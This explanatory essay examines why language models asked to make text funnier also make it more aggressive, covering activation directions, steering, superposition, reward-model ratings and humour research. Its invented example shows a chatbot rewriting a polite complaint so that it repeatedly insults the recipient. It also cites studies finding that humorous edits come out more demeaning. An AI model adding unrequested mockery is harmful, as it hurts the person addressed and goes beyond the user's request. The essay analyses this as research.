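# Humour, aggression and other entangled concepts in language models

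## What it means for two concepts to be entangled in a model

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Many people ask one to make a draft shorter, warmer, more formal or funnier, and the rewrite sometimes changes a quality they didn't mention. Researchers describe two concepts as entangled when a change in one brings a change in the other. Humour and aggression appear to be such a pair. Aggression here means hostility towards a person or group in the text, or an attack on them. It differs from toxicity (whatever an automatic detector flags), offence (what readers report) and stereotyping, though the four often occur together.

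Suppose that a customer has drafted a complaint. Both this email and the rewrite that follows it are invented.

> Dear Mr Harlow,
> The desk I ordered from your shop on 3 March arrived yesterday with one leg missing. Could you please send the leg, or else collect the desk and refund me? I would be grateful for a reply by Friday.
> Kind regards,
> Dana Reyes

She asks a chatbot to make it funnier and gets this:

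> Dear Mr Harlow,
> My desk arrived yesterday with three legs, which I assume is as high as you can count. Could you ask a grown-up in the warehouse to find the fourth, or else collect the desk and refund me? Friday would be lovely, if someone can show you where it is on the calendar.
> Kind regards,
> Dana Reyes

The rewrite is funnier, though perhaps not to Mr Harlow. It also calls him stupid three times, and the customer still needs him to send the leg. The rewrite could have been funny without insulting him. A line such as "It stands up well enough if I kneel and hold the corner, though this slows my typing" would have made fun of the customer's own predicament instead.

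In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) had Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, answer 100 ethical questions and then edit each answer to be as "humorous" as possible. GPT-4 compared each humorous edit with a plain edit, made using a prompt with no style word, and judged the humorous one more "demeaning" in 99 of 100 cases. Llama 3 is an old model by now, and the comparisons show only which edit GPT-4 judged more demeaning, not by how much. Still, such a consistent result needs an explanation, and the most popular one concerns the numbers inside the model.

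### Activations and directions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model. Each layer updates the list, partly by using information from other tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the result into a probability for every token that could come next. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It usually has thousands of entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions.

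A model's layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the same word has different activations in different sentences. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives the example "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking." A fixed list of numbers for "idiot" could record that the word is usually an insult, but not that it was meant as a joke in this sentence.

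The first sign that such spaces have a readable structure came from vectors for single words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2013 finding that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". In both pairs, roughly the same vector leads from the feminine word to the masculine one. A direction in activation space generalises that vector to a line along which a concept, such as humour, supposedly increases one way and decreases the other. If *f* is a direction of length 1 and *h* is an activation, the dot product *h · f* measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and so how much of the concept it contains.

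The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that neural networks store concepts this way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises it by writing the activation as a sum, *h* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ, with one vector for each concept present. For the customer's draft, one term might stand for complaint, one for furniture and one for politeness.

The claim that networks represent all their concepts as straight directions has clear counterexamples. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weaker claim, that networks represent some concepts this way, is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one concept, one model, one layer and one set of texts. They also point out that the mathematical proofs cover only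 the last layer, whereas experimenters usually find the clearest straight directions in the middle layers.

How researchers define a concept affects how well they can find it in a model. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model of the board game Othello, in which researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a concept from activations. Probes for "black piece" against "white piece" were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but by whose piece was on each square rather than by colour. "Humour" could easily be the wrong description too. Puns, self-mockery and ridicule may each have a direction, in which case a single humour direction is an average of them, and how aggressive it looks depends on how much ridicule the average includes.

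Two directions overlap when they are not at right angles. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular. With 4,000 dimensions, their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two concepts separately in a meaningful sense, and Lee and colleagues raise this caution about some well-known results. A cosine of 0.3 would be much harder to explain by chance, though it could still result from the texts that the researcher used to find the directions.

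Steering is a way to control a model by adding a multiple of a direction *v* to its activations while it writes, changing an activation *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is a difference-of-means vector, which is the average activation on texts that show the concept minus the average on texts that do not.

### Three claims that often run together

"Entanglement" has no settled meaning in this literature. Braun uses it for geometry: two directions are entangled if they are not perpendicular. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark for the side effects of steering, it refers to what happens to a model's scores on other behaviours after an experimenter steers one. A forum post, *Engineering the generalisation landscape of LLMs*, has "trait entanglement" for an internal coupling between dispositions, such that training a model towards one can bring out or suppress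 another. Each use is reasonable by itself. The trouble starts when evidence for one of them passes as evidence for another, so it is worth separating three claims about the email:

- The geometric claim: the model's directions for humour and aggression overlap.
- The textual claim: when the model makes a text funnier, the text also becomes more aggressive.
- The causal claim: the overlap is what makes the text more aggressive.

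Braun writes that if two directions are not perpendicular, changing the representation along one will also change the other feature. The arithmetic behind this is sound. Let *v* be the humour direction and *a* the aggression direction, both of length 1. Steering a representation *h* towards humour by α units changes the aggression reading from *h · a* to *h · a* + α(*v · a*), where *v · a* is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the cosine is 0.3, a push of 10 units towards humour raises the aggression reading by 3.

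But that reading comes from one layer, and the later layers may not use the information it detects when the model produces the insult to Mr Harlow. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. A probe can show that the activations contain information about aggression, but it takes an intervention to find out whether the model uses that information to pick the next word.

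The later layers also transform whatever the experimenter adds, and the transformation depends on what is added. The best evidence for this comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had an LLM judge (a language model that scores text) rate the output on 67 behaviours. Among pairs of behaviours with a significant effect in each direction, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the text more open about its uncertainty, while steering towards openness about uncertainty made the text less thorough. Overlap alone cannot explain these opposite signs, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so humour overlaps with aggression exactly as much as aggression overlaps with humour. The best of several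 similarity measures accounted for at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Ong and colleagues also cite work by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, who found that making steering vectors perpendicular did not remove the interference between them.

The causal claim may still be true for humour and aggression, because a rule that is weak across thousands of pairs can hold for a particular pair. But we cannot tell whether it is true from a measured cosine, however large.

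The textual claim is no better as a foundation, because text alone can't show whether a model's directions for humour and aggression overlap. The customer typed a request rather than adding a vector along one direction. Even if the two directions were perpendicular, her request could move the model along both, because the jokes in its training data that fit an angry customer tend to be jibes. Similarly, someone who sees a driver turn on the headlights and wipers whenever it rains can't tell whether they have separate switches.

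Evidence for both the geometric and textual claims still does little to support the causal claim. Training text in which jokes and insults often appear together might separately produce overlapping directions and a habit of writing insulting jokes. To support the causal claim, an experimenter has to alter the overlap and see how the writing changes. One way is to subtract from the humour direction its component along the aggression direction, then steer with the remainder. If the model still makes jokes but stops mocking people, the overlap probably caused the mockery.

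### Four candidate explanations

At least four accounts could explain why a request for humour brings aggression with it.

1. Overlapping directions. The model's directions for humour and aggression overlap, and whatever moves the activations along one moves them along the other. Superposition, the storing of more concepts than a model has dimensions, is one reason why this might happen.
2. Aggressive human humour. A good deal of what people find funny has a target. "Make this funnier" is an ambiguous request, ridicule is one ordinary way to satisfy it, and the model has made a reasonable guess that happens to be wrong for this customer.
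3. Edgy preferences. Developers train models on human ratings, often by way of a reward model, which is a second model that predicts the ratings. If raters or reward models prefer jokes with an edge, training teaches the model to supply one.
4. Faulty measurement. The link is weaker than it looks, or absent. A detector may flag harmless jokes for their rude vocabulary, or the funny texts from which a researcher computed the humour direction may have been full of insults.

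The accounts are compatible, and aggressive human humour could well cause the directions to overlap. Braun allows that some entanglement may be inherent in the concepts, as with sentiment and toxicity, since toxic text usually has negative sentiment. If humour and aggression are related in the same way, an overlap between their directions would accurately reflect how people write, and removing it might also remove something the model needs to be funny.

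When a request for a funnier email also makes it more mocking, the possible explanations predict different results. If the request was ambiguous, a clearer one, such as "funnier, but be nice to Mr Harlow", should produce an email that is both funny and kind. If the model's directions for humour and aggression overlap, the same request should lead to weaker jokes or continued mockery. If the cause is raters' preference for edgy jokes, the model should behave differently before and after training on their ratings. If the measurement is faulty, the error should become apparent when human readers replace the detector, or when the example texts include gentle jokes and unfunny insults. These tests are far from conclusive. A model with overlapping directions may have other ways to make a kind joke, such as self-mockery, and could easily pass the first test.

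The results from Jones and colleagues fit more than one of these accounts. They say they do not investigate causes, including whether a side effect is a reasonable inference from the request. Faulty measurement may also explain part of the results. To illustrate how a request for playfulness can make a text more "unpleasant", they give the example of an article on wildlife photography in which the animals "don't need your paparazzi vibes". Few readers would call that aggressive. The judge was not erratic, since GPT-4's choices matched the majority of human annotators on 84% of 200 outputs, but a small difference is enough for one text to count as more unpleasant than another.

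### When the side effect is a failure to follow instructions

A funnier email with a dig in it is not always a mistake, since a customer who had given up on the desk and wanted to vent might be delighted. It becomes an instruction-following failure when the model increases the requested quality but also changes one that the user wanted left alone. A rewrite that was rude without being funny would be a simpler failure, because the model would not have done what the user asked. Jones and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. They use "unexpected side effect" for a change that people do not expect from the request, such as an "insulting" text in answer to a request for a "light-hearted" one. An "inadequate update" is the absence of a change that people do expect, as when a request for a "thorough" text fails to make it more "detailed".

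A rewrite under a neutral instruction is a better baseline than the original draft for measuring the increase in aggression, because any rewriting can alter the tone a little. The experiment on Llama 3 used this baseline.

Establishing what the user wanted left alone is harder. Jones and colleagues relied on general expectations. They asked paid annotators to imagine telling someone to edit prose, "such as an email/essay/blog", to have more of one quality, and to say whether they would expect a second quality to increase too. A pair counted only if all three annotators agreed. But they also instructed the annotators to treat any change that made the text worse (insulting, angry or hateful) as unexpected. An annotator who thought ridicule was a normal part of being funny therefore could not say so, and the second explanation depends on that opinion.

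An explicit instruction avoids the problem. If the customer had written "make it funnier and keep it polite", anyone would count the jibes at Mr Harlow as a failure. The case for calling them a failure is weaker when she asks only for a funnier message, because the only evidence of what she wanted to keep is that her draft was courteous and she is still waiting for a desk leg.

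## Why a network might store two concepts along overlapping directions

Training could make a model's directions for humour and aggression overlap in several ways. A network with too few dimensions to give every concept a separate direction might place concepts that often occur together close to each other. Humour and aggression might also share ingredients, such as exaggeration or a victim. Or the people whose ratings are used to train chatbots might favour rudeness when it is funny. The overlap should grow or disappear under different conditions depending on which explanation is right, so experiments could in principle tell them apart. The overlap's possible effect can be calculated, and it is the same under every explanation.

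### The arithmetic of an overlap

If the humour and aggression directions have a cosine of *c*, a push of α units towards humour raises the aggression reading by α*c*. At a cosine of 0.3, a push of 5 units raises it by 1.5. The part of the push at right angles to the aggression direction is much longer, at about 4.8 units, and does not change the aggression reading.

Whether 1.5 is a large push depends on how far apart polite and insulting texts lie along *a*. If the gap is 3 units, the push takes a polite email halfway to an insulting one, but if the gap is 30, probably nobody would notice. Estimating the size of a side effect therefore requires knowing the gap and the strength of the push as well as the cosine.

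Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, as given earlier. At a cosine of 0.016, the same push of 5 units would change the aggression reading by only 0.08. A cosine of 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero if directions spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. But if the relevant activations vary mainly within 100 of them, the standard deviation is 0.1, and a cosine of 0.3 is only 3 standard deviations from zero.

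An experimenter can remove the overlap by subtracting the aggression component and steering with *v* − *c* *a*. By the same arithmetic, this leaves the aggression reading unchanged and still raises the humour reading by 1 − *c*² per unit of steering. The correction reduces the humour gain by 9% for a cosine of 0.3 and by 64% for a cosine of 0.8. A modest overlap therefore can't force a model to be rude in order to be funny. At most, it makes rudeness the default when something pushes the model towards humour and nothing offsets the added aggression.

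### Superposition

The standard explanation for overlapping directions is superposition. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as small overlaps do little harm.

The idea is older, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration, using networks small enough to draw. Each network received a list of numbers *x*, which recorded how strongly some made-up features were present. It compressed the list into fewer numbers and then tried to rebuild it as

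*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*W* *x* + *b*)

The columns of *W* are the feature directions, and each entry of *W*ᵀ*W* is the dot product of two of them. If two features overlap, the presence of one therefore changes the rebuilt value of the other, an effect called interference. A slightly negative *b* pushes small amounts of interference below zero, and the ReLU removes them by replacing negative numbers with zero.

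With five features and two dimensions, how the network stored the features depended on how rare they were. When they were common, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, the directions from the centre to neighbouring corners have a cosine similarity of 0.31. Rarity helps because rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere.

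Humour and aggression are both absent from most text, so they fit the description. But the features in this experiment were independent of each other, so the experiment doesn't explain why any particular pair would overlap. On this account, humour is as likely to overlap with furniture as with aggression. The overlap should also be small, because a model with thousands of dimensions has much more room than the pentagon, where fitting five features into two dimensions produced the large cosines.

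The theory can explain why humour would overlap with aggression in particular only if it accounts for which features occur together. Elhage and colleagues tested features that always occurred together and features that never did. All the networks in this table had two dimensions.

| Features | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|
| Two pairs whose members never occur together | Members of a pair point in opposite directions |
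| Two pairs whose members always occur together | Members of a pair lie at right angles |
| Three pairs whose members always occur together, each pair present in under about 5% of examples | Members of a pair lie side by side |
| The same three pairs, each present in roughly 25 to 50% of examples | Each pair merges into a single direction |

Training puts features that constantly occur together at right angles when it can, because any overlap would interfere each time they occur. In a larger network, with two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, features that occurred together were also nearly perpendicular, and the overlaps fell between features from different groups. If language models worked like this network, humour and aggression would overlap less *because* they occur together, and humour would be more likely to overlap with an unrelated concept such as tax law.

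Co-occurring features end up along nearby directions only when the network runs out of room, and in the tightest cases it keeps only their sum and discards the difference. Complete merging seems unlikely for humour and aggression, because a model that kept only the sum could not tell a pun from a threat, and even small chatbots can. The two concepts could still be stored at right angles or along nearby directions, and the toy networks don't show which applies to a language model. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

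### How correlations in text shape the geometry

Pairs of real concepts usually occur together some of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of texts are funny and 5% are aggressive. If the two were unrelated, 0.25% of texts would be both. If 1% are both, the correlation is about 0.16, even though four out of five funny texts aren't aggressive. Whether humour and aggression are actually correlated like this depends on how people joke, but the theoretical question is how such a correlation would affect a network.

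Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the made-up features with words. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words, and recorded which appeared in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. Then they trained the same kind of compressing network to rebuild the record. Because the features were known words, they could compare the directions the network learned with how often the words occurred together.

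They found that interference can help. A passage that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas". If the two directions overlap, "December" adds to the rebuilt value for "Christmas", and this usually moves the value in the right direction. The clearest example is "Beatles", which the network rebuilt very poorly when given that word alone. It did much better when given the whole passage, with the band members' surnames and other related words, and this was true for 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When similar passages lacked the word, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

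The same explanation could apply to humour. If insults appear with jokes more often than by chance, an insult is some evidence that a passage is joking, and overlapping directions let the network use that evidence without extra computation. But when somebody strengthens only the humour direction, the overlap that improves predictions on typical text also adds unintended aggression, much as strengthening "Christmas" would add some "December".

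In these experiments, co-occurring concepts end up closer together when the network has few dimensions for the number of concepts it stores. With 200 dimensions for the 10,000 words, related words formed distinct clusters. With 800, the clustering weakened, but it returned with weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Weight decay favours overlap between related words because that arrangement needs smaller weights. Storing every word separately and filtering out the interference takes squared weights that add up to roughly the number of words (10,000), while storing only the broad patterns of which words go together takes a total of roughly the number of dimensions (200 in the smaller network).

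The earlier toy networks used right angles because their data differed from ordinary text. The two members of a pair always appeared together but with unrelated strengths, so a single direction could not record both. In ordinary text, a few broad patterns explain much of the variation in which words appear, and a network can use those patterns to fill in individual words. Prieto and colleagues make much the same point in a footnote.

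Language models plausibly meet the conditions for overlap, since they seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions and developers commonly train them with weight decay. In Braun's example from older word vectors, subtracting "man" from "doctor" and adding "woman" gives roughly "nurse". The directions for gender and profession overlap, presumably because particular genders and professions often appeared together in the training text.

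But the effect was uneven in the word experiments. As the researchers added dimensions, the names of the months moved to right angles while Roman numerals kept their overlapping arrangement. In one network of 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words depended on the helpful overlap described above, while the network could not rebuild another 4,073 well without the ReLU. Nobody has shown which group humour would resemble. The network also rebuilds word lists rather than predicting text, and Prieto and colleagues say they have no complete mathematical account of when each arrangement forms.

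If correlations in the training text are the cause, humour should also overlap with other things that accompany it, such as slang and informality, in proportion to how often they occur together. Its overlap with aggression should shrink in a wider model, unless the model uses the extra dimensions for more concepts. It should also shrink in a model trained on text without the insulting jokes. If the overlap survived that removal, or were much larger than for other pairs that co-occur as often, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. A cosine near zero would be weaker evidence against it, because superposition also allows concepts to be stored at right angles. The weakness of the theory is that, without a separate measure of how crowded a model is, it can explain almost any cosine after the fact.

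### Concepts with shared parts

Two concepts can also lie close together without occurring together more often than other pairs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict where one American city lies relative to another, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, but the network still learned a map. A linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities, and neighbouring cities lay close together along the probe's two directions. The network also used the map. Its accuracy fell only from 98% to 93% when the researchers removed everything except the coordinates, but it fell to 22% when they removed just the coordinates.

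A network might store humour and aggression along overlapping directions because the two concepts share properties. Both can involve exaggeration, sarcasm, surprise and making someone look bad. Elhage and colleagues distinguish features such as "cat" and "car" from mixtures such as "cat plus car", though they say that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to give. Humour could well be a mixture by this standard. In that case, what researchers call the humour direction is a sum of simpler directions, some of which may also be part of the aggression direction.

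Suppose that humour consists of surprise, wordplay and exaggeration in equal parts, that aggression consists of hostility, contempt and exaggeration, and that all five ingredients are at right angles to each other. The ingredients are invented, but the geometry is exact:

*v* = (surprise + wordplay + exaggeration) / √3

*a* = (hostility + contempt + exaggeration) / √3

The humour and aggression directions each combine three ingredients and share one of them, so their cosine is 1/3, even though no two different ingredients overlap. Moving 5 units towards humour raises the aggression reading by about 1.7. All of that increase comes from exaggeration, the shared ingredient, and hostility does not change.

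In the complaint about the desk, such a push might produce "I have now eaten eleven dinners off the floor and the dog has started to treat me as an equal". A probe might well score this as more aggressive than the original draft, though the only person it insults, if anyone, is perhaps the customer. If the shared ingredient were a target of ridicule instead, the same push could produce the jibes about Mr Harlow's counting. The cosine is 1/3 in both cases, so a researcher who wants to know whether an overlap is harmful has to find out what it consists of.

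The two concepts also remain distinct, because wordplay and hostility each belong to only one of them and later layers can still read the two separately. On this account, the directions would overlap even in a network with unlimited dimensions.

Evidence that one component can serve several concepts comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. *SparseRM* (2025) used them on Gemma-2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, to find the components that best separate good from bad answers on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The ten most useful included one labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another labelled "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". People who are joking often say things that aren't true, so a component for joking can help to detect falsehood even if the model distinguishes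 jokes from lies. The labels are short descriptions, though, and may fit the components badly. The example illustrates the mechanism but concerns truth rather than hostility, so it doesn't show that humour and aggression share a component.

If humour and aggression overlap because they share a part, the overlap should depend on the type of humour. A direction computed from ridicule should overlap considerably with aggression, and one computed from puns hardly at all. Subtracting the shared part from both directions should remove the overlap, but making the model wider should not by itself reduce it. Evidence against this explanation would be puns overlapping with aggression as much as ridicule does, or an overlap spread thinly over hundreds of components with nothing recognisable in common. Insults among the funny texts would also produce a shared part, so these tests need funny texts without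 insults.

### Ratings that reward rude jokes

After a model has learned from ordinary text, it can be trained on human ratings, usually by having raters choose the better of two answers. If raters forgive rudeness when it makes them laugh, this training could link humour and aggression even if the original text had not.

The idea is plausible, but it is easy to confuse two versions of it. Let *F* be 1 if an answer is funny and 0 if not, let *R* be 1 if it is rude and 0 if not, and write the reward model's score as

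score = β₁*F* + β₂*R* + β₃*FR*

A kind joke scores β₁ and a rude joke scores β₁ + β₂ + β₃, so the rude joke scores higher only if β₂ + β₃ is positive. Suppose that rudeness by itself lowers the score by 2 points, so β₂ = −2. If β₃ = 1, a joke makes rudeness more forgivable, but a kind joke still scores higher, so training won't encourage insults. If β₃ = 3, the rude joke scores higher, and training will encourage rude jokes. The hypothesis requires this second case, so it isn't enough to show that raters like jokes or that they tolerate rudeness.

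Published analyses of human ratings mostly estimate the separate effects. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examines seven collections of preferences. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find how paired answers differ and a language model to describe each difference, then estimates how much each one changes an answer's chance of winning, allowing for length. The results depended heavily on who was judging. On Reddit, a witty joke or one-liner in place of advice raised the chance of winning by 3 percentage points, and slang or other informal language raised it by 7. Annotators for HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons collected by Anthropic, and for PRISM, a set of conversations on controversial topics, disliked both jokes and informality. In PRISM, a neutral and formal tone that avoided inflammatory language raised the chance of winning by 9 points.

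The most suggestive result for the rude-joke hypothesis comes from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models. A refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, and Movva and colleagues report that the votes against refusals often favoured toxic content. So some widely used ratings reward material that a cautious developer would reject. But these visitors may have been voting against the refusal rather than enjoying an insult. The analysis also estimated each feature's effect in a separate regression that controlled only for length, so it doesn't estimate β₃.

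In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) looked for 40 traits chosen in advance, listing "uses more humour" and "is more offensive" separately. An LLM judge decided which of two answers showed more of each trait, and the researchers compared its decisions with people's votes. In 10,000 conversations from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, neither humour nor offensiveness was among the five most encouraged or five most discouraged traits. Longer answers and tidier formatting mattered far more. In PRISM, people favoured more polite and less casual answers, consistent with Movva and colleagues' findings.

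The absence of humour and offensiveness from those lists is weaker evidence than it looks. Findeis and colleagues multiply agreement with the votes by the share of comparisons in which a trait is relevant, so a rare trait gets a low score even if people react to it strongly. Offensiveness may be very rare. When they compared ten more recent models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts, the judge couldn't call either answer more offensive in any of the nearly 5,000 comparisons. They had filtered out offensive prompts, and presumably few users were asking for insulting jokes. Still, people can't reward rude jokes they never see, and models seem to produce few of them in ordinary conversations.

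Reward models give more direct evidence, because the chatbot trains against them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one built so that its components can be inspected. A component that GPT-4o labelled as covering privacy, respect and responsible communication was more active in answers that people preferred. That suggests a penalty for rudeness in general (a negative β₂), but it doesn't show whether a good joke cancels the penalty.

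Researchers could test this fairly easily by writing a plain version, a kind joke, a rude remark and a rude joke for each of a few hundred replies, then scoring them all with several reward models. If the hypothesis is right, rude jokes will score higher than kind ones when both are equally funny, and training on votes from Reddit will strengthen the link between humour and aggression more than training on the choices of HH-RLHF's annotators. If the kind jokes consistently score higher, ratings probably work against the link.

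Even a clear success would not show that the two directions had moved closer together, since training may change only how later layers use them. Showing that ratings had created an overlap would require measuring both directions before and after training and finding that the angle between them had shrunk.

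## How closely humour and aggression go together in human jokes

A model can learn from its training text to link humour with aggression only if the two go together in what people write. Theorists of humour have long disagreed about how closely they are connected, and researchers have since collected hundreds of thousands of relevant jokes and ratings. Most of this evidence concerns offence, or people's descriptions of their own habits, rather than aggression itself, so it supports only a rough answer.

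### What theories of humour say about hostility

Superiority theory, the oldest account of humour, holds that people laugh out of a sense of triumph over someone else. *Play-mirth theory*, a paper that reviews the main theories, describes it as the view that humour is a form of aggression. If that is right, the jibe about Mr Harlow's counting is funny because it lets the reader feel cleverer than him, and asking for a funnier email more or less means asking for someone to be put down. The usual objections are that puns, nonsense and jokes at one's own expense are funny too, and that plenty of aggression isn't funny, such as an email that simply calls Mr Harlow an idiot.

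Incongruity theory, which goes back to Kant and Schopenhauer, attributes humour to a clash between meanings or expectations. For example, a customer might write that a desk with three legs is arguably a large stool. The theory can explain why this is funny even though the joke harms nobody. A joke can be both incongruous and hostile, but according to this theory the hostility isn't what makes it funny.

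In 2010, Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren proposed benign violation theory, the idea that people find something funny when it seems wrong and harmless at the same time. *Offensive or amusing?*, a paper on brands that tease each other online, lists many kinds of violation. Teasing and sarcasm threaten someone's identity, puns break communication norms, and absurdities break logical ones. Hostility is therefore one of several sources of humour, and too much of any violation offends people instead of amusing them.

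Whether a violation is harmless depends on who is judging. Kant and Norman (2019), in *You Must Be Joking!*, argue that the theory has to separate the joke-teller's perspective from the listener's and allow for the social distance between them. The customer's friends might well enjoy the line about Mr Harlow's counting. Mr Harlow is a stranger to her and the butt of the joke, so he is the reader least likely to find it harmless. A model that learned from jokes about people who weren't present could easily write one that amuses other people but not the person it is sent to.

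The theories predict different patterns in ratings. If superiority theory is right, the more hostile of two jokes should tend to be funnier. Incongruity theory gives no reason to expect a relation. Benign violation theory suggests that a little hostility makes a joke funnier and a lot makes it less funny, which could produce a correlation near zero even though hostility strongly affects how funny a joke is.

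### Aggressive humour as one style of four

Psychologists often use the Humor Styles Questionnaire, which Rod Martin and colleagues published in 2003, to measure how people use humour. People rate how much they agree with 32 statements, eight for each of four humour styles. In *The German Version of the Humor Styles Questionnaire*, Ruch and Heintz (2016) explain that the styles differ in what the humour is for and whom it harms.

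| Style | Purpose | Who is harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliative | Better relationships | Nobody | Joking a lot with close friends |
| Self-enhancing | Help for oneself | Nobody | Cheering oneself up with humour |
| Aggressive | Help for oneself | Other people | Teasing people who make mistakes |
| Self-defeating | Better relationships | The joker | Putting oneself down to make friends laugh |

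The aggressive scale seems to measure hostility to some extent. *The Relationship Between Humor Styles and Forgiveness* reports that people who score high on the aggressive scale also tend to score high on a standard hostility scale.

The correlation between affiliative and aggressive humour is weak and varies from sample to sample. It was 0.25 in *Experimentally Manipulating Items Informs on the (Limited) Construct and Criterion Validity*, −0.15 in *Validation of the humour styles questionnaire in healthcare professionals*, and 0.08 in *White-Matter Structural Connectivity in Relation to Humor Styles*, a brain-imaging study of about 30 people. Aggressive humour was more consistently related to self-defeating humour, with correlations of 0.21, 0.28 and 0.45. Perhaps some people like jokes that have a victim, whether the victim is themselves or someone else.

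Some of the positive correlation may only reflect how much people joke, since someone who jokes often has more chances to be both kind and cruel. When the first of those studies used a version of the questionnaire that focused on the humour in each statement, the correlation between affiliative and aggressive humour rose to 0.61. The aggressive scale is also the least reliable of the four. Ruch and Heintz cite adaptations in which its internal consistency, a measure of how closely people's answers to its statements correlate, was as low as 0.55, compared with 0.77 in the original.

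These correlations compare people rather than jokes. A woman who sometimes teases her colleagues and at other times tells them silly stories contributes to a positive correlation even if none of her jokes is both friendly and hostile. The questionnaire is more useful as evidence that friendly humour is common. In the brain-imaging study, people scored an average of 5.3 out of 7 for affiliative humour and 3.1 for aggressive humour, though some may have been reluctant to admit to aggressive humour.

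The link between humour and aggression also depends on the kind of humour. *The German Version of the Humor Styles Questionnaire* compared the four humour styles with people's ratings of their own comic habits. Aggressive humour was associated with sarcasm, satire, cynicism and wit, while affiliative humour was associated with fun and, more weakly, with nonsense. A customer who asks for a "witty" email may therefore be asking for something closer to aggression than a customer who asks for a "silly" one.

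### Ratings of humour and offence for the same texts

A better test is to have people rate the same texts for both qualities. The largest such effort was HaHackathon, a competition to build programs that detect humour and offence. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (*SemEval-2021 Task 7*, 2021) assembled 10,000 short English texts for it, 8,000 from Twitter and 2,000 from a joke collection on the data-sharing site Kaggle. Twenty Americans rated each text, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70.

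The raters first said whether each text was meant to be funny, whatever they thought of it, and if so, how funny it was from 1 to 5. They also rated how offensive it was in general, counting a text as offensive if it attacked someone for belonging to a group or would upset many people. Separately, they said whether it offended them personally. By majority vote, they classed 6,179 of the texts as humorous, and these had an average funniness of 2.24.

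Jokes rated funnier were rated slightly less offensive. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.16 overall, −0.03 for tweets (no different from zero) and −0.42 for the Kaggle jokes. The Kaggle figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the texts. They searched the collection for words associated with common targets of hate speech, then took 1,000 jokes that made fun of the target group and 1,000 that only mentioned it. The −0.42 therefore describes how people react to jokes about groups such as fat people or Muslims, and may not hold for jokes in general.

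Noise in the ratings probably isn't hiding a strong positive relation. Individual raters agreed poorly about funniness (0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and much better about offence (0.52), but an average over 20 people is much more reliable than a single rating. By a standard formula, this much disagreement would shrink a correlation between the averages by only about a sixth.

The relation between offence and funniness depends on who is rating. In *Don't Take it Personally*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 121,622 ratings of humorous texts and found that funniness correlated at −0.13 with general offence and −0.19 with personal offence. General offence made almost no difference to men's funniness ratings, though personal offence did. Both lowered women's ratings, and the negative relation grew stronger with age. A chatbot trained on the votes of young men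 might therefore learn a much smaller penalty for offensive jokes than one trained on the votes of older women.

These results count against a simple version of superiority theory, in which nastier jokes are funnier. They count less against benign violation theory, since a correlation can't show whether a little offence helps. Raters may also not count mild mockery as offensive. The rewritten email calls Mr Harlow stupid, but raters could reasonably give it zero for offence because it doesn't attack him for belonging to a group and wouldn't upset many people.

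### Jokes compared with other text

Making a plain email funnier means turning it into a joke as well as making the joke good. The correlations above concern only how good a joke is. Jokes could be more aggressive than ordinary prose even if the best jokes were the least aggressive.

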